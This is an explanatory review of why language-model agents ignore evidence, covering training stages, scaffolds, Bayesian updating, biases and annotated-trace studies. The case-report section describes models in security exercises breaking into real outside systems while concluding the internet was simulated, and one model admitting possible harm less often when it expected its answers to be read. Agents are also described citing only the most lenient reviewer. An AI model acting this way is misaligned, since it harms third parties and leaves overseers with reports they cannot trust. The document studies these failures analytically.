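# Why language-model agents ignore evidence: the model, its training or the software around it

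## What is being asked: agents, base models and correct updating

In a simulated genetics experiment, an AI agent suspected that gene G008 was causing a fault, tested the gene in three different ways, and each time got a result that fitted another cause better. It ran 14 more experiments and then named G008 as the cause.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes this run, one of 420 that the team recorded with seven language models. Such an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, where the model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Companies and laboratories use these agents to write software, search records, answer customers and, increasingly, plan and interpret experiments. Researchers who read the records of such runs keep finding related faults. Agents collect a result and never use it, settle on a hypothesis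 before testing it, or keep a belief that their own data contradict.

How to fix an agent that ignores evidence depends on the cause. A developer can rewrite the software around a model fairly quickly. If the cause is how the model was trained, only whoever trains it can do much, and if the cause is the type of neural network, more training may not help at all. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues called the faults properties of the "base model" that better agent software alone cannot repair. That answer treats several questions as one, partly because "base model" has two meanings.

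### From text predictor to agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. After each prediction, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that such a model treats an instruction as just more text to complete.

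Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training comes next. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce responses that this network scores highly. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, where they learn to write out long reasoning before they answer.

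*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training sequence for six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then gave it "mid-training" on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which already included records of agents at work. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to produce five specialist versions (one for search, another for scientific reasoning, and so on), merged them into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. During the reinforcement learning, the model acted in an environment and a verifier scored the outcome. A successful agent gets the same reward from such a verifier whether it weighed its evidence or ignored it. The G008 agent was wrong about the cause but proposed a repair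 that restored the simulated organism to health, so a verifier that checked only the repair would have rewarded the run.

A finished model still only produces text. Software called the scaffold turns it into an agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model, which writes its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the scaffold's stopping rule ends the run. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is called the trace.

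*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as plan, act and observe. It distinguishes the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which adds components such as tools and memory. Elsewhere, either word can mean all the software around the model, and "scaffold" has that broader meaning here.

The model's parameters usually do not change during a run, so an agent learns from an experiment only because the result is in the history and influences the text the model writes next. A scaffold that cuts or summarises the history can therefore lose evidence even if the model is not at fault. It also follows that an agent's "belief" is only a hypothesis or probability that it states or that its actions presuppose. Reid and colleagues give a similar warning about their own vocabulary. When they write that an agent plans, they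 mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a person, and they imply nothing about a human-like mechanism.

### Two meanings of "base model"

People who train models use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. *From Tokens To Agents* defines the term this way, and developers often publish the base version of an open model alongside the instruction-tuned one.

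People who build agents use "base model" to mean whatever model sits under the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues use the term this way when they divide an agent's behaviour into a base-model part and a scaffold part, and the models they tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) had all been through post-training. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) even uses the phrase "instruction-tuned base LLMs", which is a contradiction in the terminology of training.

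A reader who knows only the training sense of "base model" will take "a property of the base model" to mean that next-token prediction on human text produced the fault. An experiment that swaps scaffolds around a finished model cannot show that pretraining caused the fault, because it could also have come from instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It is clearer to call the finished model that a scaffold runs the "underlying model" and the same network before any post-training the "pretrained model".

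### Three questions and the comparison each one needs

To tell whether the fault lies in the underlying model or in the scaffold, researchers have to run several models under several scaffolds on the same tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes the full version of this design, in which every model runs several times under every scaffold. The variation in scores then splits cleanly into parts due to the model, the scaffold, particular pairings of the two, and chance differences between repeated runs.

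Public leaderboards rarely have that structure, and the missing combinations of model and scaffold distort the estimates. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses 166 runs of coding agents in which 93 models appeared in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds ran only one model. Across all the runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. Their share fell to 14% among the runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. Even a clean split describes only the scaffolds that were tested. If two scaffolds do nearly the same thing, the scaffold share will be small, even if a third might have helped a lot.

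If the underlying model is responsible, the fault could come from either pretraining or post-training. Finding out which requires comparing the same model before and after post-training, preferably with the stages in between. Developers of closed models do not offer the earlier versions, so, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, comparisons among closed models cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models. The paper therefore tests open families built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) similarly compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, and could follow the change from stage to stage for two of them.

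Comparisons of this type have two weaknesses. First, a model that treats instructions as text to complete will seldom make a usable agent, so the test has to be limited to short questions that a pretrained model can answer, and the results may not hold for a run of thirty steps. The second weakness is newer: *K2-Horizon* and presumably other recent models are trained on agent records during mid-training, so a model may already have been trained on examples of agents handling evidence before post-training begins.

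The remaining question is whether the network's design, or architecture, hinders correct updating, or only what the network has learned. The direct test is to train different architectures on the same data. *K2-Horizon* comes close to this with a dense model of 32 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, and a sparse model of 36 billion, which uses about a seventh as many. But both are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, in which each position in the text can draw on every earlier one. A difference in how the two models used evidence would therefore reveal something about the effect of sparsity, but little about whether the transformer design is an obstacle.

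An indirect test keeps the architecture and changes the training. If even one retrained transformer learns to update correctly, the architecture was not what prevented it, at least on that task. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the training data was poorly chosen. Arguing for a limit in the architecture requires mathematics, or small models trained on problems where the right answer is known exactly at each step.

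### What a correct update looks like

To say that an agent ignored or underrated a result, one needs a standard for how far the result should have moved it. Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule, which for two competing hypotheses takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more likely the first hypothesis was than the second before the result was observed. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The posterior odds are the odds an agent should hold after seeing the result.

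Suppose an agent has to identify a metal ion in a solution. It assigns 80% probability to ion A and 20% to ion B, so the odds are 4 to 1 for A. It then adds a reagent and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the ion is B as if it is A. The likelihood ratio for A against B is 1/10, so the odds for A fall to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. The probability of A is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the agent should now assign 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%, to A and about 71% to B.

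Working backwards from an agent's final belief shows how strong it took the evidence to be:

| Probability of A after the test | Odds of A to B | How many times likelier under B the agent treated the result as | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 | ignored |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.7 | underweighted |
| 29% | 0.4 | 10 | correct |
| 10% | 0.11 | 36 | overweighted |

The agent at 60% has moved in the right direction, but it has treated a tenfold difference as if it were less than threefold. A reader of its trace might well still give it credit for revising its belief.

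Keeping a belief despite contrary evidence isn't always an error, either. If the agent had started out 95% confident in A, with good reason, the same result should have lowered its confidence to about 66%, still in favour of A. Whether an agent is stubborn or just well informed depends on its initial confidence and the strength of the evidence, and usually nobody knows either number in a trace from real work. This is a good reason for experimenters to build artificial tasks in which they set both.

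Researchers often take the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition, so a piece of evidence should shift every agent by the same amount wherever it started. In the ion example, the correct shift is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and the agent at 60% shifted by about 1.0, or about 43% of that. Laubrock applied this measure to the prior, the other term of the rule. He told models how common each of two classes was and compared the shift in their log-odds with the change in prior odds he had stated. Pretrained models shifted too little, and most post-trained models shifted too much.

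Two further consequences of the rule are useful for judging agents. The order in which results arrive should not matter, as long as the likelihood ratios stay the same, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds, however interesting it looks.

### Where evidence gets lost

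An agent that ends up with the wrong belief may have failed at any of several earlier points. It may never have sought the decisive evidence. It may have obtained a result but not drawn on it in anything it wrote afterwards, which is called evidence non-uptake. It may have drawn on the result without changing its belief. Or it may have changed its stated belief but carried on as before.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each kind of failure is. Its audit of 100 failed runs by twelve models attributes 72 to mishandled evidence. In 5 of these, the agent never ran the decisive check. In 10, it adopted a project owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. In 25, it replaced a documented rule with its own and defended the replacement through several submissions. In 21, it ran a test that printed the violation but made no correction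 in any of its four submissions. In the other 11, it repaired the reported instance but still did not meet the underlying rule. These categories do not match the stages exactly, because an agent that overlooks a printed violation looks the same from outside as one that accepts it and does nothing.

*Not sought.* Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between pragmatic actions, which advance the task, and epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for the next choice. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube around to see its far side doesn't bring it closer to being solved, but may show which move to make. Even an agent that updates correctly can't use an observation it never made. The scaffold can be responsible for this failure, since an agent can't run a test it has no tool for. Liu and colleagues propose comparing,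 with the same task and model, an agent that is explicitly given the needed action and one that only has it available. The gap between them would measure whether the agent can recognise what it is missing.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. In 97.54% of runs on one set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw help text stating that a certain command would return the full solution. It used the command in 0.53% of runs. This is hard to call a failure to search. It may not be pure inattention either, since the model could have taken the command for a form of cheating, and the two rates don't rule that out.

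An agent that seems to read evidence without believing it, as in the G008 run, may instead have failed to see what each hypothesis would have led it to expect. Gogleva and colleagues tested the parts of such investigations separately. They showed the models two candidate causes, the result each one predicted and the actual result. Six of the seven models interpreted decisive results almost without error and kept or dropped a working hypothesis as they should. When the models were given a complete log of experiments together with the predictions, accuracy was still between 0.88 and 1.00. With the same log but no predictions, it fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models could apply a likelihood ratio that somebody had all but worked out for them, but had trouble deriving one. If this explains the agent's failure, a prompt telling it to be more open-minded would do little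 to help.

An agent can believe evidence but fail to act on it. The final result is a poor guide to this failure, because agents can also act correctly without good reason. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) scores web-browsing agents separately on their investigation, reasoning and decision. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and website type, agents made the right decision more often than they reasoned correctly from what they had found.

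A trace shows what information an agent had and what it did next. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Evidence to Action* that neither establishes what the model relied on internally. Annotating the trace cannot establish this either, because an agent may cite a result that had no influence on it or respond to one it never mentions. Showing influence requires changing the evidence and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

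### Biases, and what a bias score can show

Much of the vocabulary for these faults comes from the psychology of human judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits the hypothesis one already holds. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic experiment. Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, which they had to discover by proposing further triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 hears "yes", which feels like support. But both rules give that answer, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the test cannot tell them apart. Only six participants reached the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule,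 nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

Psychologists still argue about what this shows. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* defends a more favourable view of human rationality and suggests explanations other than confirmation bias. Testing the cases that one's hypothesis covers is often a good strategy, but it fails for the rule Wason chose.

Anchoring means giving undue weight to what one saw first. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the term famous in 1974, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a numbered wheel in front of participants, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. For an agent, the anchor might be the first tool result or a guess in the user's request. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not matter,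 so an experimenter can test for anchoring by presenting the same results in a different order.

Premature commitment is settling on a hypothesis before testing it, so that later evidence no longer changes the agent's course. A similar error in medicine is premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering alternatives after finding a plausible diagnosis. Premature commitment is more extreme than anchoring, in which an agent still updates on evidence but too little. A committed agent behaves as if its hypothesis had a probability of 100%, and no finite likelihood ratio can change a probability of 100% or 0%.

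Researchers can measure all of these in language models, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends batteries of such tests. A test score describes a regularity in behaviour, which could come from the training text, reinforcement learning, the wording of the prompt or the architecture. The cause need not resemble whatever produces the bias in people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. In one task, the participant must indicate whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Like people, the models wrongly reported matches more often for "lures", letters that had appeared nearby but in the wrong place, than for other non-matching letters. But the models also reported matches on 33% of those other letters, against 7% for people. Because the error rates differed so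 much, the similar lure effect does not establish that models and people share a mechanism.

Models can pick up a bias from reading about it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave models scientific reports on loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Models showed a stronger bias in their own later choices when the report described a stronger one, and they showed loss aversion even when the text explicitly called it a bias.

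A model's familiarity with published tests can also hide a weakness in its reasoning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors on the classic tests, possibly because they recognise the problems from their training data. A model that solves Wason's 2, 4, 6 puzzle, for example, may have seen it in training. Gogleva and colleagues avoided this by inventing the genes and signals in their experiments, including the names, so that an agent could learn about the system only by testing it.

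## Case reports from real use

Outside artificial tasks like Gogleva and colleagues', much of the evidence of this failure comes from case reports, which describe in detail one or a few runs where an agent had the evidence but carried on as before. A case report can establish that the failure happens in current models and that it does damage. Case reports are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people tend to write up a run after something has gone wrong. They are an even poorer guide to why it happens, because several causes can leave the same trace.

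### A false statement in the prompt

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes the most serious case. During security exercises, four of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. Each prompt included the false statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Two of the models found signs that they had reached the real internet but decided that they were looking at a simulation.

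One of them, Claude Mythos 5, noted that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When it found genuine web domains, it took them as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was. The other, an unnamed research model of similar ability, reasoned about the question for roughly 50,000 tokens. It matched a security certificate to the genuine one, but noticed that some replies came back implausibly fast and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

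To test whether the models could read the evidence at all, Anthropic showed the tool outputs one at a time to fresh instances of the same model and compared their verdicts with what the original instance had written during the run.

| Model | Read as real during the run | Unclear or not addressed | Read as simulated | Read as real when shown singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 79% |
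| Research model, while deliberating | 31% | 31% | 38% | 66% |

So the models were able to recognise the evidence. But the fresh instances judged each output without the earlier context, including the false statement, so the gap doesn't measure neglect alone. An agent that trusts its instructions starts with high prior odds that it is in a simulation. If the statement justified odds of 1,000 to 1, a certificate ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would only lower them to 100 to 1. Anthropic suggests the prior odds are also high because many of the environments in which it trains its models really are simulations.

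Trust in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Three independent results of that strength would bring the odds to even, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Its trust should also have weakened as the evidence came in, but it grew. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to a harmful plan, but in around 15% by action 250. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. Given the same evidence, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when the question came as a private note and in 13% otherwise.

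In another set of replays, Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the target was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit itself, this raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When a tool's output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it went looking for a simulated alternative.

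The model may have kept going partly because it tends to continue what it has already started. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came just before the next action, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns came in between.

In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It accepted that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of replays. Further proof that the company was real didn't change its behaviour, as one would expect, since it already accepted this. A notice refusing permission cut how often it engaged the company's system from about 69% to 23%. The model did respond to evidence about the assumption behind its plan when it was shown that evidence.

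Anthropic's interpretation of these records has changed. In July it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it called their reasoning biased and regretted basing such strong claims about what Claude believed on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had trained the models and had the full traces, yet it revised its diagnosis within six weeks, so outsiders reading a trace should be slow to offer one.

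Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training either. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it, so reinforcement learning did not obviously reward them. Anthropic also took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on more tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this variant averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. More training of this kind evidently reduces biased reasoning, whatever its cause.

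Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as these four. But it was searching for internet access and break-ins, so it would not have counted an agent that misread its evidence and harmed nobody.

### Agents and their own results

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two agents each worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. Both ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and nobody gave them false information. Each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments. One had to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its parameters. The other had to design an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate.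 The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs contain two nearly opposite errors. In one, the agents gave too much weight to weak experiments, dropping sensible hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that the internal workings of such models offer no advantage for the task. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. An experiment too small to detect an effect will usually fail whether or not the effect exists, so its failure has a likelihood ratio near 1.

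The agents gave too little weight to criticism. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports, although the other reviews were far harsher.

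Another model, Claude Fable 5, showed a similar fault when Kirgis and colleagues asked it, before the main runs, to improve the scaffold based on pilot runs. It put too much weight on a single sample and changed rules throughout the scaffold, without seeming to fix the basic problems.

Both agents gave up marketable findings for negative ones, and the one studying personality traits ran a comparison that overturned its own headline claim, so stubbornness alone does not explain their failures. The team's members disagree about what went wrong. Their suggested causes include poor judgement, a lack of creativity and "epistemic lock-in". The set-up may also have contributed. The agents had to deliver a paper, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper. A software fault also reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and the agents lost accumulated context each time.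 Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because both runs failed in the same ways.

They repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw many of the same failures. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude or OpenClaw. But they changed the model and the scaffold together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

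It takes an expert to see that those agents misjudged their experiments, but Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a task where the contradiction is in the agent's own table. The agent has a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and must find out whether the arrival times of photons distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp first burst of light at the detector. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first. The spread of the arrival times is almost the same for both particles 10 metres from the track, though it is a tempting measure to use.

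Eulig ran the task 28 times, with Claude Opus 4.6 in 20 runs and two Gemini 2.5 models in the other eight. In four of the 20 and three of the eight, the agent reached a result that held up where it had demonstrated it, but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or extended it to distances where it failed. (The conference abstract of *Position* gives four of eight. The full paper classes one more Gemini run as an ordinary failure, because its result did not hold up either, and this probably accounts for the difference.)

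In run 19, the agent used its measurements to reject one false claim but then overlooked them when choosing its best measure. Eulig had planted the claim in the prompt, that electrons produce a larger share of early light than muons. The agent measured the shares, found the reverse and rejected the claim. It then chose the spread of the light in time as its best measure, arguing that geometry alone spreads a muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the share of early light as unreliable, although muons had the larger share at all three distances it tested: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25.

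All five Opus agents that received the false claim rejected it, which makes a general inability to use contrary evidence unlikely. In run 19, the agent tested what it had read in the prompt but didn't test its own explanation, though one run can only suggest a pattern.

A run with Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to judge. The agent's rule was that muon light is always more spread out in time than electron light. At 25 metres it found the opposite, with a spread of 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. It attributed this to scattering and called its measure robust. When Eulig pooled the data from many runs, muon light again had the larger spread at that distance. The agent was right to discount the reversal but gave the wrong reason, since the reversal was a chance fluctuation among very few photons.

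Eulig claims only that such failures exist and does not say how often they occur. He classified all the runs himself from the agents' final reports, and did not check whether the explanations in those reports were the actual reasons for the agents' choices.

### What a model remembers against what it sees

In other cases the evidence conflicts with something the model learned in training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro that played an original early Pokémon game. A thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which is not in the original game. The agent repeatedly decided that it needed the tea and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

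In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have partly worked, as the model avoided several mistakes of this type, though it may also have lost useful knowledge. The comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the false belief came from pretraining. Such beliefs may have persisted for a different reason. Google's team uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where misinformation about the game gets into the agent's goals and summaries. The model then reads its own error at every step as if it were an established fact, and undoing it can take a very long time. A scaffold that stores those notes and returns them to the model helps preserve the mistake, even if the model made it.

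Chatbots can do something similar within a minute. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes videos by a YouTuber called FatherPhi, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens if you hold a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. All three predicted that the free end would swing down. He then held the pen level with one hand on live video and asked ChatGPT what had happened. It answered, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected," and stuck to this in the argument that followed, even though chatbots are known to yield to their users.

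A problem with vision remains possible, although Science News rules it out because the chatbots could name the pen's colour and brand. A model can read a brand name from one clear image, but it has to compare several to notice that a pen did not move. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, sees the videos as a sign that systems built on language models cannot think through events as people do. The videos would look the same if the models had not registered whether the pen moved.

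Gemini 3 has also rejected evidence of the current year. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release, and it insisted that it was still 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, it accused him of trickery and was not persuaded by news articles, images or screenshots of search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it had access to live information. Some suspicion was reasonable, since screenshots are easy to fake, but the model also doubted recent events when nobody was trying to persuade it of anything. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a newsletter writer describes asking it to edit nonfiction about recent events, which it treated as "a purely fictional scenario".

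The evidence points to post-training as the cause, although the more obvious explanation is that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, by fine-tuning copies of its pretrained version on the same 10,000 prompts with different sets of responses. The copy trained on responses from a later Gemini model still doubted the dates on documents from 2026, but the doubt largely disappeared in the copy trained on responses from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Both copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same prompts, so the difference must have come from the responses. The Gemini responses produced almost as much doubt even after the team removed the examples that mentioned dates.

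## Annotated records of scientific agents

Measuring how often agents neglect evidence requires checking many ordinary runs, including successful ones, for the same faults. Ríos-García and colleagues did this in the April 2026 study that traced the faults to the "base model". In one half of the study, they compared success rates across models and scaffolds. In the other, they examined how agents reached their answers, whether or not the answers were right, and found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs.

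### The tasks

The team built agents on three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) and ran them more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In several domains, the tasks are workflows whose steps a specialist would know in advance. An agent might download crystal data and train a model to predict how stable each material is, simulate a melting solid, place a molecule on the surface of a catalyst, or operate a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by scanning it with a fine tip.

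In other domains, the agent has to discover something hidden. It identifies metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates, works out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra, or reconstructs a network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points. In the eighth domain, it plans how to make a target molecule from ingredients it can buy within a budget.

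For the analysis of reasoning, the team kept only traces from ReAct, a scaffold that asks the model to write down a thought before each tool call. The study's other scaffold doesn't ask for one, which leaves less reasoning to annotate. The sample came to 626 traces, balanced across models, domains and levels of difficulty. (Science News gives 619.)

### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the traces in two passes. In the first, it read each trace in stretches of 20 messages and labelled what the messages contained. These labels are the nodes of the graph.

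| Node | What counts as one |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise |
| Test | any action that seeks information, from an experiment to a database lookup |
| Evidence | any reply from a tool |
| Judgment | an interpretation that goes beyond repeating the reply |
| Commitment | a conclusion that the agent won't revise, although the evidence does not fully support it |

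Claude could infer a commitment from the agent's behaviour, but it had to find the other nodes in the text. It also labelled final answers and could mark a tool call as neutral if the call only did housekeeping, such as copying a file.

In the second pass, Claude connected the nodes with six types of arrows, called edges. Suppose an agent suspects that a solution contains silver. It adds hydrochloric acid, sees no precipitate, writes that silver would have produced a white one, and proposes zinc instead. A "tests" edge runs from the silver hypothesis to the addition of the acid, and an "observes" edge runs from that step to the clear solution. An "informs" edge runs from the clear solution to the judgment about silver, and a "contradicts" edge runs from that judgment to the silver hypothesis. An "updates" edge runs from the silver hypothesis to the zinc hypothesis. The sixth type, "competes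 with", joins two hypotheses that the agent is weighing against each other. Claude had to support every node and edge with a quotation from the trace.

A program then searched the finished graphs for predefined patterns. Most of the faults are defined by a missing edge. Evidence non-uptake is an evidence node with no outgoing "informs" edge, an untested claim is a hypothesis with no "tests" edge, and premature commitment is a commitment to such an untested hypothesis. A fixed belief trace is a whole run with no "updates" edge. The program also searched for good practice, such as "refutation-driven belief revision", where evidence leads to a new hypothesis, and "convergent multi-test evidence", where several independent tests bear on one hypothesis. For most patterns, a trace counted if it contained at least one instance.

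### Two runs by Claude

In the study's main example of non-uptake, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which reveals the surroundings of the atoms in a molecule. The agent knew the formula, C18H14O2, and used a tool to look up molecules with that formula. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the right one. The agent wrote that it would work out which one matched the data, but it calculated the number of rings and double bonds instead.

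Two messages later, the agent said it was looking back at the list and would focus on the methyl esters. It next simulated methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has 16 carbon atoms and so cannot have been on a list of molecules with 18. The agent kept guessing structures and never worked through the 20 on the list.

The annotation has no edge from the list to any of the agent's later thoughts. That seems a fair summary, but a human reader could have scored the run differently, because the correct answer is a methyl ester and the agent, which mentioned the list twice, may have got that idea from it.

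In the other run, Claude's agent suspected that its compound was the isopropyl ester of 2-(dimethylamino)benzoic acid and simulated that molecule's spectrum to check. An isopropyl group contains two identical methyl groups with six hydrogen atoms in total, so the simulated spectrum had a signal for six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm. The measured spectrum had a signal for only three hydrogens, at 1.43 ppm. The agent noticed the difference and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."

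The agent then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. It wrote that simulations are approximations and can contain errors, and it cited four features of the measured spectrum as the key evidence. Simulation error doesn't justify the answer, because a simulation can misplace a signal slightly, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure. Three of the four features come from the acid half of the molecule, so they would look much the same for many other esters of that acid, and their likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. The fourth, a signal split into four, counts against the agent's answer. A hydrogen next to one methyl group gives a signal split into four, but the isopropyl ester has a hydrogen next to two, which gives a signal split into seven.

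In this run, the agent obtained the evidence and wrote down a correct interpretation and the right conclusion, but it didn't change its answer. The graph has a "contradicts" edge with no corresponding "updates" edge, a pattern the study calls contradiction without repair.

### The rates

Ríos-García and colleagues found at least one unused result in 68% of the traces and at least one untested claim in 53%. In 71%, the agent never updated a hypothesis. Contrary evidence led to a new hypothesis in 26%, and in 7% the agent used several independent tests to test one hypothesis.

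The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Fixed belief trace | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Contradiction without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Premature commitment | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Refutation-driven belief revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
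| Convergent multi-test evidence | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| Evidence-guided test redesign | 47% | 62% | 16% |

Claude performed best of the three models and revised its beliefs in the most traces, but it also left results unused in the most traces. gpt-oss-120b had by far the lowest rate of this non-uptake, yet it seldom revised its beliefs and made the most untested claims. This suggests that non-uptake doesn't measure how badly an agent reasons.

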